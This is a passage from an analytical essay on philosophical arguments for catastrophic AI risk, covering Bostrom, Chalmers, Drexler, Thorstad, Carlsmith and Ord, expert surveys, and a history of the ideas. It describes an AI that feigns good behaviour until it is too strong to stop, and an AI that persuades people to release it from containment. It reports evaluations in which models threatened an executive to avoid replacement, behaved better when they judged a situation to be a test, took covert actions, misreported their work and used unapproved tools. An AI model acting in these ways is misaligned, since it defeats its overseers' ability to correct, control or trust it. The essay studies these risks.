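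Bostrom added the condition that no other action has higher expected value for the system. Suppose the system also has a very slight preference for saving electricity, and the electricity for a recount is worth a millionth as much to it as success. By recounting, it would lose 0.000001 to gain 0.0000009, so it stops. With a fixed target, the disaster depends on the system having no other goal at all. An unlimited target is more dangerous, because a slight preference for saving electricity won't outweigh a planet's worth of new paperclips.

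Another remedy is to let the system stop once it is 95% sure of success. Bostrom replied that it might still reach 95% in some way no human would think of. That's true, but a system that accepts any adequate plan has no special reason to choose a terrible one.

### Getting the goal wrong

Besides the obviously bad goal of maximizing paperclips, Bostrom considered goals that sound kind. The philosopher John Danaher goes through several in a post on the IEET website. Someone who tells a superintelligence to make people smile may expect it to tell jokes, but it could get smiles more reliably by paralysing everyone's face into a grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation. In a related failure, which he calls infrastructure profusion, a system turns everything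 within reach into equipment for some harmless-sounding task.

Yudkowsky argued that a nearly correct goal can be nearly worthless, as when you dial nine digits of a phone number correctly and get the tenth wrong. But if you get one digit of a house number wrong, you may end up next door. Human values could be like either, and the case for catastrophe is much stronger if they are like phone numbers. *Superintelligence 12*, from the online reading guide to the book, points out that failures of this kind allow no second try, but also that they require makers who are skilled enough to build an agent of unprecedented competence and still get its goal badly wrong.

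Bostrom argues that testing an AI first may not reveal that it is dangerous, because it could make what he calls a treacherous turn. He describes this in a passage republished as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. A weak system with bad goals has a reason to behave well, because people will then trust it and give it more power. Once it is strong enough that they can't stop it, that reason disappears. Years of good experience with AI could therefore mislead us, since "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The system needn't plan this from the start. One that wants to make its sponsor happy may give helpful answers for years, until it is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Danaher objects that the idea has "significant epistemic costs". If a safe system and a treacherous one would both behave well,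 no amount of good behaviour can reassure us, and we might already have built a dangerous AI without knowing. This is a real problem, but mainly for tests of behaviour. Researchers would have another kind of evidence if they could read a system's goals from its internal workings, though they can do this only in part.

### The control problem

The control problem is how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers does what they want. Bostrom divides the possible methods into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. He thinks capability control could help for a while but would eventually fail, because a superintelligence would get around the limits in ways we hadn't imagined. That leaves motivation selection. Bostrom distinguishes four kinds, which Danaher discusses in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014).

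Direct specification means writing the rules down, as Isaac Asimov did for his fictional robots. One of his rules forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, which a superintelligent robot might obey by putting everyone into a coma. Domesticity means giving the system modest ambitions, such as only answering questions correctly. But it might seek vast computing resources to make sure of its answers, and it would need to share our idea of what counts as modest. Augmentation means starting with a being whose motives we trust, such as a good person, and making it more intelligent. Danaher worries that this could magnify hidden flaws, or that greater intelligence might corrupt even someone like Florence Nightingale.

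Indirect normativity means giving the system a procedure for finding out what to value instead of a list of values. Bostrom proposes that it should do what we would have wanted it to do "if we had thought about the matter long and hard". Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes the philosophical theory behind one version, in which asking what is right means asking what we would decide if, for example, we knew more. The approach is attractive because nobody has to finish moral philosophy first and we don't impose today's mistakes on the future. But people still have to choose the procedure, including whose wishes count and what to do when people would reach different conclusions. A small error in the procedure could be as dangerous as an error in a list of values.

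### Chalmers on values and containment

Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity discusses many of the same issues. He distinguishes internal constraints, on how an AI system works and what it values, from external constraints, on its contact with us.

He considers building systems that answer questions or carry out set tasks but have no goals of their own, and thinks they might be safer and a useful first step. But he expects autonomous AI to arrive eventually, if only through brain emulation, so he sets limited systems aside. For the rest of the discussion he assumes that AI systems have goals and preferences, while admitting that this "may be a sort of anthropomorphism". Together, these two decisions reduce the problem to which goals to give the machine, and leave out the option of not building a machine with goals of its own.

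Emulated or enhanced humans would probably share our basic values, with faults that we at least understand. Programmers might write the values of other systems directly, but if a system learns its values, they can only influence the result, by choosing its starting state, its learning method and the actions they reward. Good values might also get lost later, for example if an emergency forced a well-meaning system to build a powerful successor before it could get the successor's values right. Indifference would be dangerous too, since a system that valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence would have no lasting reason to keep us around.

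The main external constraint Chalmers proposed was to develop AI inside a simulated world and watch it from outside. The simulation can't be perfectly sealed, because anything we learn by watching it can affect us. A superintelligence that could talk to us could persuade us to let it out, and human texts alone would let it model our psychology. He therefore advised people to avoid communicating with early systems and to tell them as little about us as possible. AI companies have instead trained models on human writing from the start, and many people talk to these models every day.

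Chalmers contrasts Hume's view of rationality with Immanuel Kant's, which is the most serious philosophical rival to the orthogonality thesis. On the Humean view, a perfectly rational being could want anything. On the Kantian view, some values are more rational than others, and Kant thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If intelligence brings that kind of rationality, an intelligence explosion would also cause a "morality explosion". We would have less control over the machines' values, but those values might be better than ours. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain.

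Bostrom can accept much of what Kant says and still keep his thesis, because he defines intelligence as skill at planning and prediction. A Kantian would have to show that a system can't become very good at planning and prediction without also becoming moral, which is harder to believe. Even if Kant is right, we might not be safe. Chalmers notes that a case can be made that it would be objectively good for more intelligent beings to replace us, so a perfectly moral machine might conclude that it should replace us.

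### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, by then a researcher at FHI, took up the option that Chalmers had set aside. He argued that superhuman capability could arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. To develop a drug, one system might propose molecules, another predict side effects and a third plan the trials, with people choosing between the results. Each system would finish its job and stop. Together they could outperform any human team, yet none would need a goal for the world as a whole.

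Drexler expected AI systems to speed up AI development by automating more and more of the research that produces new AI, including new services, so capability could explode without a single agent that rewrites itself. He also thought that a world well supplied with such services could defend itself against a rogue agent. He disputed the assumption that the most capable system will be a unified agent with long-term goals, and therefore also the claim that one agent would gain a decisive advantage. His proposal doesn't challenge orthogonality or instrumental convergence.

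The main reply is that people want agents. A manager who has to approve every step will lose out to one who can hand over the whole job, so companies have a strong incentive to stop requiring human approval. The market has since largely moved toward agents, and AI companies now sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks. Someone could also combine many narrow services into a system that behaves like an agent, whether or not anybody meant to build one.

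These replies show that agents are likely, but Drexler's distinction still partly holds. An agent that spends two days on a software project still has a bounded task. It may have no goals after the project is done, and no preference about whether it or another copy gets the next one. Bostrom's argument requires a system with goals that extend far into the future and that it will defend against its makers.

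### Thorstad on power-seeking

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that this isn't enough to show that agents would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often conflate. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity in an existential catastrophe.

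Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Very few people want to rule the world. To get from the first claim to the third, we need a reason to think that AI systems would have no such scruples, or that their scruples would be outweighed by their other goals.

One reason might be that training goes wrong, and researchers have many small examples of this. A system rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see any. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that no known example comes close to what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. Language models understand far more about what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model,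 to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That experiment shows that the model can give the right answer. A treacherous system could give it too, and a system may act differently with real tools than its answers in a conversation suggest.

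Thorstad's criticism of mathematical arguments for power-seeking is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Suppose an agent can switch itself off or go on to one of three other states, and it values the four outcomes at 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and switching off has the highest value in only six. With 99 other states, it has the highest value in one case in a hundred. Since being switched off closes every other option, most such agents would avoid it.

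But Thorstad asks us to replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same counting argument implies that most agents would choose to go there, so we could make dangerous agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same, we are no longer relying on the number of states, and the original count is little evidence about shutdown either.

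He also doubts that we can learn anything about real agents by shuffling rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her or commit any of the many other crimes he could against her. Most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but he didn't get his values by shuffling. His parents, genes and upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and training does the same for an AI system.

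The weakest part of Thorstad's case is the standard he sets. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad is answering, claims only that some misaligned systems would seek power over humans in high-impact ways. One such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe if it had a decisive advantage. Companies also run many copies of the same few models, so a flaw in one model could appear in thousands of places at once. Thorstad shows that we can't infer a catastrophe from the usefulness of power alone. But one remains possible, and we need evidence about it from real systems and how people train them.

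### The charge that goals were hand-written

Critics often object, with some justification, that the argument belongs to an earlier kind of AI, in which a programmer writes a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, and the machine maximizes it literally. Bostrom (2006) wrote in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* that it would be up to a superintelligence's designers to "specify its original motivations". In the paperclip and smiling examples, too, a machine carries out a short instruction far too literally. Modern language models, by contrast, learn from vast amounts of text, then from examples and people's ratings, and they usually understand what a user means.

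Bostrom, however, accepted that a superintelligence might understand us, writing of the smiling and happiness examples, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But understanding what we meant doesn't make it care, and it might use that understanding to hide its real goal until it was safe to act. Chalmers had also considered learned values in 2010, and orthogonality doesn't depend on how a goal gets into a machine.

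So the objection works against the examples but not the main idea, and it changes the fourth premise. The difficulty used to be writing down a goal with no loopholes. Now it is making sure that training has produced the goal we wanted and that the system will keep to it in situations unlike its training. Learning may make the problem easier, because a model can learn concepts of harm and honesty that nobody could define. But it also makes mistakes harder to find, because nobody can read the goal in the code.

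### What recent models do

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested 16 models from several companies. They gave each model control of an email account at an invented firm, where it discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was hiding an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, threatened to expose the executive in 96% of runs. In another version, the researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It made the threat in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it decided the situation was a test.

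The result supports Goal Pursuit, since models sometimes took harmful steps to avoid replacement although nobody had told them to protect themselves. It doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situation to leave the models few other options. The gap between 55% and 6.5% gives some support to the treacherous turn, though a difference in behaviour during tests is far from a long-term plan to deceive. The experiment provides no evidence about a decisive advantage.

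In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. They taught the models to reason about rules against such actions, then tested them on 26 evaluations unlike the training. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. This weakens the claim that training can't remove bad behaviour. But the models often recognized that they were being evaluated, and the researchers found that this made them behave better, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

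A more recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercial model that OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

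Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less honest, which supports a practical version of orthogonality, in which greater ability doesn't automatically bring better values. A single comparison between two models can't establish a trend, though, and the dishonesty might be a defect of training rather than a sign of a lasting goal. Reaching for unapproved tools fits Goal Pursuit on a small scale, because the tools were useful for the task, but it is far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

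The case also differs from Bostrom's story about testing, in which the researchers see only good results, too much money is at stake for anyone to stop, and they release the system. Here the tests found problems and the company gave up a release. According to Zeff, the company will instead work on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable. The treacherous turn remains possible, since it concerns a system capable enough to pass the tests.

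The best recent evidence against the fourth premise comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI systems as alignment researchers. The systems proposed training methods and data to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods significantly reduced all ten. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the automated researchers hadn't used, to longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The automated researchers' methods worked better than ideas from experienced human researchers, and starting from human ideas didn't improve their results.

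If AI systems can do this work, safety research might speed up along with capability, instead of falling behind it as Bostrom feared. But the method needs a benchmark for each failure, and researchers don't have one for a system that behaves well until it no longer has to. Going from the original model to one 4.7 times as large is also a small step compared with going to a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-characterized failures. For those failures, their results weaken the claim that we can't correct a system's behaviour, but they don't affect the claims about orthogonality and decisive advantage.

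## Putting probabilities on unprecedented catastrophe

The argument from superintelligence to catastrophe has several uncertain steps, and how much it should worry us depends on how likely it is that all of them are true. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI takeovers to count, so Bostrom, Ord and their colleagues treated probability as a degree of belief. Giving an AI catastrophe a probability of 10% means being as confident that it will happen as you would be of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

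Two people can disagree about the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe without either having made a mistake, but each person's probabilities have to be consistent. Nobody can coherently think an AI takeover is more likely than an AI disaster of any kind, for example. The probabilities also have to change in the right way when new evidence arrives. We can check someone's forecasts of ordinary events, since about a tenth of the things they call 10% likely should happen. We can't check forecasts of extinction this way, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and we would expect to survive another year whether the risk is 1% or 10% a century.

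Probabilities let people compare very different dangers by expected value. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord points out that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and argues that the effort to reduce the risk is nowhere near proportionate. To rank problems properly, we also need to know how much each risk would fall with more work, which is often harder to estimate than the risk itself.

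### Considerations that reverse a plan

Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for a fact or argument that would reverse a plan if we took it into account. One example is the comparison in his "Astronomical Waste" that turns an argument for hurrying into space into an argument for safety.

Suppose a safety project would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points if it worked as intended, but raise it by 0.2 points if its main effect was to speed up AI. If the chance of speeding up AI is 20%, the project lowers the risk by 0.04 points on average. If the chance is 40%, it raises the risk by 0.02 points. Even a careful estimate can lead us to do the opposite of what we should if it leaves out one consideration. Bostrom took this as a reason to spend more on analysis, since we may not have found all the crucial considerations yet.

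Leslie's doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had thought of earlier, would greatly raise the probability that humanity has a short future if it were sound. It belongs to anthropic reasoning, which asks what we can infer from our own position as observers. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and we initially give the smaller total a probability of 5%. If you are like a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your place in the order of births is a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion. This raises the odds of the smaller total from 1:19 to 1,000:19, and its probability from 5% to 98%.

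Bostrom, who wrote his doctorate on such problems, found the argument inconclusive because it depends on which group of observers you treat yourself as a random member of, and he saw no agreed way to choose the group. Some philosophers reply that your existence is evidence that many people exist, which shifts the odds a thousandfold the other way and cancels the argument exactly. Bostrom rejects that reply because the same reasoning would make us nearly certain, without looking, that the universe is enormous.

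The argument stayed marginal to the case about AI because it raises the probability of early extinction from any cause, and so gives no reason to worry more about machines than about viruses. How it affects the probability of an AI takeover depends on whether machines count as observers. If they do, a takeover followed by trillions of machine minds is the kind of long future that the argument makes less likely. Philosophers who wanted a probability for AI catastrophe therefore had to derive it from claims about AI.

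### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. They include:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
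| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. Ord explained that he started from the overall view of AI experts, who gave roughly even odds that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century. He put the chance of catastrophe, if that happened, at about one in five, which made the overall risk about one in ten. Others could check the expert opinion behind the even odds, but the one in five was his own judgement about how well we would manage.

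Ord warned against treating his numbers as precise or completely objective, and said that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, which he put at one in ten, that means about 3% to 30%. If his other estimates stay the same and the risks are independent, the total risk ranges from about 12% to 36%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found even a factor of three surprisingly narrow for this subject, and couldn't tell what the AI estimate covered. Ord mostly describes a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and the deliberate misuse of AI, and doesn't clearly say whether the estimate includes them.

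Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten, and thought that someone who put it at one in a hundred wasn't far from him, because it wouldn't take much evidence to close the gap. One in a hundred is odds of 1:99, and one in ten is odds of 1:9, so evidence eleven times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one would bring the sceptic to Ord's figure. Ord was right about this, although people who disagree about AI risk also tend to disagree about what would count as such evidence.

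In *The Precipice Revisited*, written almost four years after the book came out, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for AI were mixed. In the 2026 interview he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he describes as capable of taking over the world, with an 80% confidence interval from about three years to more than a hundred. These figures imply a 50% to 90% chance of such AI within the next century. If the chance of catastrophe once it arrived were still one in five, the risk of catastrophe over the century would be 10% to 18%. But this is only an extrapolation from his method, and five years of work on language models could have moved the one in five in either direction.

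### Carlsmith's six premises

Ord's estimate for AI has two parts. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the problem into six, so that readers could see where they disagreed. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the deadline is 2070:

| Premise | Probability |
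|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems that people deploy seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
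| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He allowed a 20% chance that the second premise was false mainly because collections of specialized systems might do most of the work, much as Drexler had proposed. He gave the third only 40% partly because ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and because a system that successfully hides its aims is a fairly specific thing to expect. Between the fourth and the fifth lies the difference between about six Hurricane Katrinas and the end of human control, and he thought people might well correct the problem in between.

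The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks, and the systems have improved faster than most people expected in 2021. Someone who therefore raises the first two premises to 95% each gets 8.9%, even if their view of how hard alignment is hasn't changed. The third and fifth premises matter more because they are the least certain. Halving both to 20% gives 1.3%, and doubling both to 80% gives 20.6%.

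Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, thirteen months after he made the report public, he added a note raising his estimate to above 10%. He had asked readers from the start not to rely heavily on the numbers, and said he gave them because a phrase like "significant risk" makes it harder to see what people disagree about.

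### Polling the experts

At FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the participants. The median estimates were a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by then. They held another poll at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, where 35 respondents gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Both groups were small and consisted of people who had chosen to attend a conference on the subject. Sandberg records that an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* also circulated at the 2011 meeting.

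Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried to reach a wider range of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups, including the most cited AI researchers and the participants in two AI conferences in Oxford, and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be developed by 2040–2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. Respondents put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at about one in three. That figure covers more than existential risk, because an outcome can be bad without being permanent.

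Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run much larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

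Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey answers this well, noting that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A committed minority therefore probably didn't produce the result. But many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question, and who may know much more about training neural networks than about how societies lose control of things.

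The wording of the question also affected the answers. Grace's team asked other respondents, chosen at random, how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. A disaster from loss of control can't be more likely than a disaster from AI in general. So either respondents to the narrower question thought of a scenario that the general question didn't bring to mind, or many respondents had no settled probability to report.

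The Forecasting Research Institute ran a newer exercise between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asking AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* was about AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, a disaster that humanity might recover from. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

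| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to reach that size, and some expected warning events to prompt protective rules first.

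*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Someone could support that policy whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 2% or 50%.

### False precision and borrowed numbers

In September 2026 a senior safety researcher at Anthropic wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such a figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. This is a fair criticism of how people often use these numbers. Ord and Carlsmith attached warnings to their estimates, but "one in ten" is easier to repeat than the warnings. The objection is less fair as a criticism of giving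 a number at all, since a phrase like "a real possibility" has no more data behind it and could mean anything from 1% to 60%.

Multiplying the probabilities of premises can make a conclusion seem too unlikely. Two premises that each seem 50% likely give 25% when multiplied, but the right answer is 45% if the second would be 90% likely once the first had come true. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so he was right to multiply them. But it is hard to vividly imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and anyone who can't will probably treat the later premises as too independent of the earlier ones. Long lists of premises also lower the estimate. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% will put any ten-premise argument at 35% or less. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits that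 by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

This kind of estimate also leaves out disasters that could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore called his 5% figure a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and suggested adding a percentage point or two. He also left out disasters in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, so the figure doesn't cover all existential risk from AI.

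I think the most serious objection is that the estimates aren't independent. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talks to most about these issues are "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and expected this to distort his thinking in ways he couldn't easily correct. MichaelA worried that readers would anchor on Ord's figures, and said that merely learning them had moved his own views quite significantly towards Ord's. If ten people each adjust towards the same book, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the book itself. Estimates can also vary greatly depending on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard about AI risk, the audience answered a question adapted from Grace's survey, and its mean estimate was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers.

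*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers that 241 models from 33 developers gave to Grace's question. The result matches Ord's figure but is hardly independent evidence for it, because the models were trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about that figure.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Twelve years before *The Precipice*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had examined the opposite problem, estimates that are too low. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound and ¬A for its being flawed. Then:

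P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a one in a million chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

One in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the risk of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3%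 chance of at least one error. The analysis did contain a mistake. When the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if it hadn't survived. Their corrected calculation still found the risk to be tiny.

For AI, this argument works mainly against confident dismissals of the risk, and doesn't support an estimate of 10%. Anyone who argues that the risk is one in a billion needs to be almost certain that their argument contains no error, and nobody has an argument about AI that good. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error barely changes an estimate that is already fairly high, but the chance of error in arguments about superintelligence isn't small. Suppose there is only an even chance that a 10% estimate rests on a sound argument,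 and we think the risk is 1% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 5.5%, so allowing for error nearly halves the estimate.

### Refusing to give a number

Defenders of these estimates reply that declining to give a probability doesn't avoid the question. AI Impacts argues that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already acting on a guess about the future. Price (2023), a philosopher who helped to lead Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, likewise argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that risk management in general has to work with rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options, because there is nothing better.

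When we refuse a precaution against a disaster, we act as if the probability of the disaster is below some limit, even if we never state it. We can sometimes calculate that limit. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that might kill 8 billion people, and suppose we value each life at $1 million. The lives are worth $8 million billion in total, so refusing the precaution makes sense only if we think the disaster is less likely than one in 8 million.

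Price adds that the burden of proof isn't equal, because the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a limit at least as strict as that for commercial flights, about one serious accident in 10 million. Like others, he answers the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing out that people's estimates of the risk from AI are much higher. But critics doubt those estimates, so his answer works only if we already give the estimates some weight.

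The defenders are right that every decision implies something about the probabilities, but usually it implies only that a risk is above or below some threshold. That is enough for many decisions. A risk from AI anywhere between 1% and 40%, for example, is a good reason to pay for safety research. Other decisions need a much better estimate than anyone has. In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, it can be best to launch at once if the risk is 5% but to wait several years if it is 10%. Carlsmith's central estimate could change enough from one day to the next to reverse that choice.

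## Who originated the ideas and who made them respectable

Bostrom, Chalmers, Ord and Carlsmith gave the danger from AI its definitions, premises and probabilities, but people had been writing about it for more than a century. How much credit the philosophers deserve depends on whether the credit is for stating an idea, giving it the name that lasts, systematizing it as an argument that others can check, or legitimizing it by getting it a hearing among academics and officials. Different people often do these things, sometimes decades apart. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959 and named it in 1965, but Chalmers was the first to break it into premises for a philosophical audience, in 2010.

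These are the best candidates for each contribution, though older ones may yet turn up:

| Idea | Stated | Named | Systematized | Legitimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may take over | Butler 1863, Turing 1951 | No single term | Bostrom 2014 | Bostrom 2014 |
| Intelligence explosion | Von Neumann 1949 (nearly), Good 1959 | Good 1965 | Chalmers 2010 | Chalmers 2010 |
| An off switch may fail | Good 1970 | No early term | Omohundro 2008 | Bostrom 2014 |
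| One power may dominate | Cade and Jones, both 1966 | Bostrom, by 1998 ("singleton") | Bostrom 2006 | Bostrom 2014 |
| Intelligence needn't bring morality | Hume (in general), Bostrom 1998 (about AI) | Bostrom 2012 ("orthogonality") | Bostrom 2012 | Chalmers 2010, Bostrom 2012 |
| Shared subgoals | Ryan 1977 (in a novel), Omohundro 2007–08 | Omohundro 2008 ("drives"), Bostrom 2012 ("convergence") | Omohundro 2008 | Bostrom 2012 |
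| Giving a machine the right goal | Williamson 1947 (in fiction), Good 1959, Wiener 1960 | Yudkowsky 2001 ("Friendly AI") | Yudkowsky 2001 | Chalmers 2010, Bostrom 2014 |
| The paperclip example | Yudkowsky, March 2003 | Nobody in particular | Bostrom, mid-2003 | Bostrom 2014 |
| Existential risk | Many writers after 1945 | Bostrom 2001 | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom and Ćirković 2008 |

Apart from Hume, academic philosophers hardly appear in the "Stated" column before 1998, but they fill the last one.

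### Before the philosophers

Much of the early history comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute when he wrote *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk up to 1993, in thirteen dated entries. None is the work of an academic philosopher, and most are by novelists, mathematicians and engineers. The closest to an exception is Laszlo Versenyi's 1974 paper "Can Robots Be Moral?", which Muehlhauser cites only as further reading.

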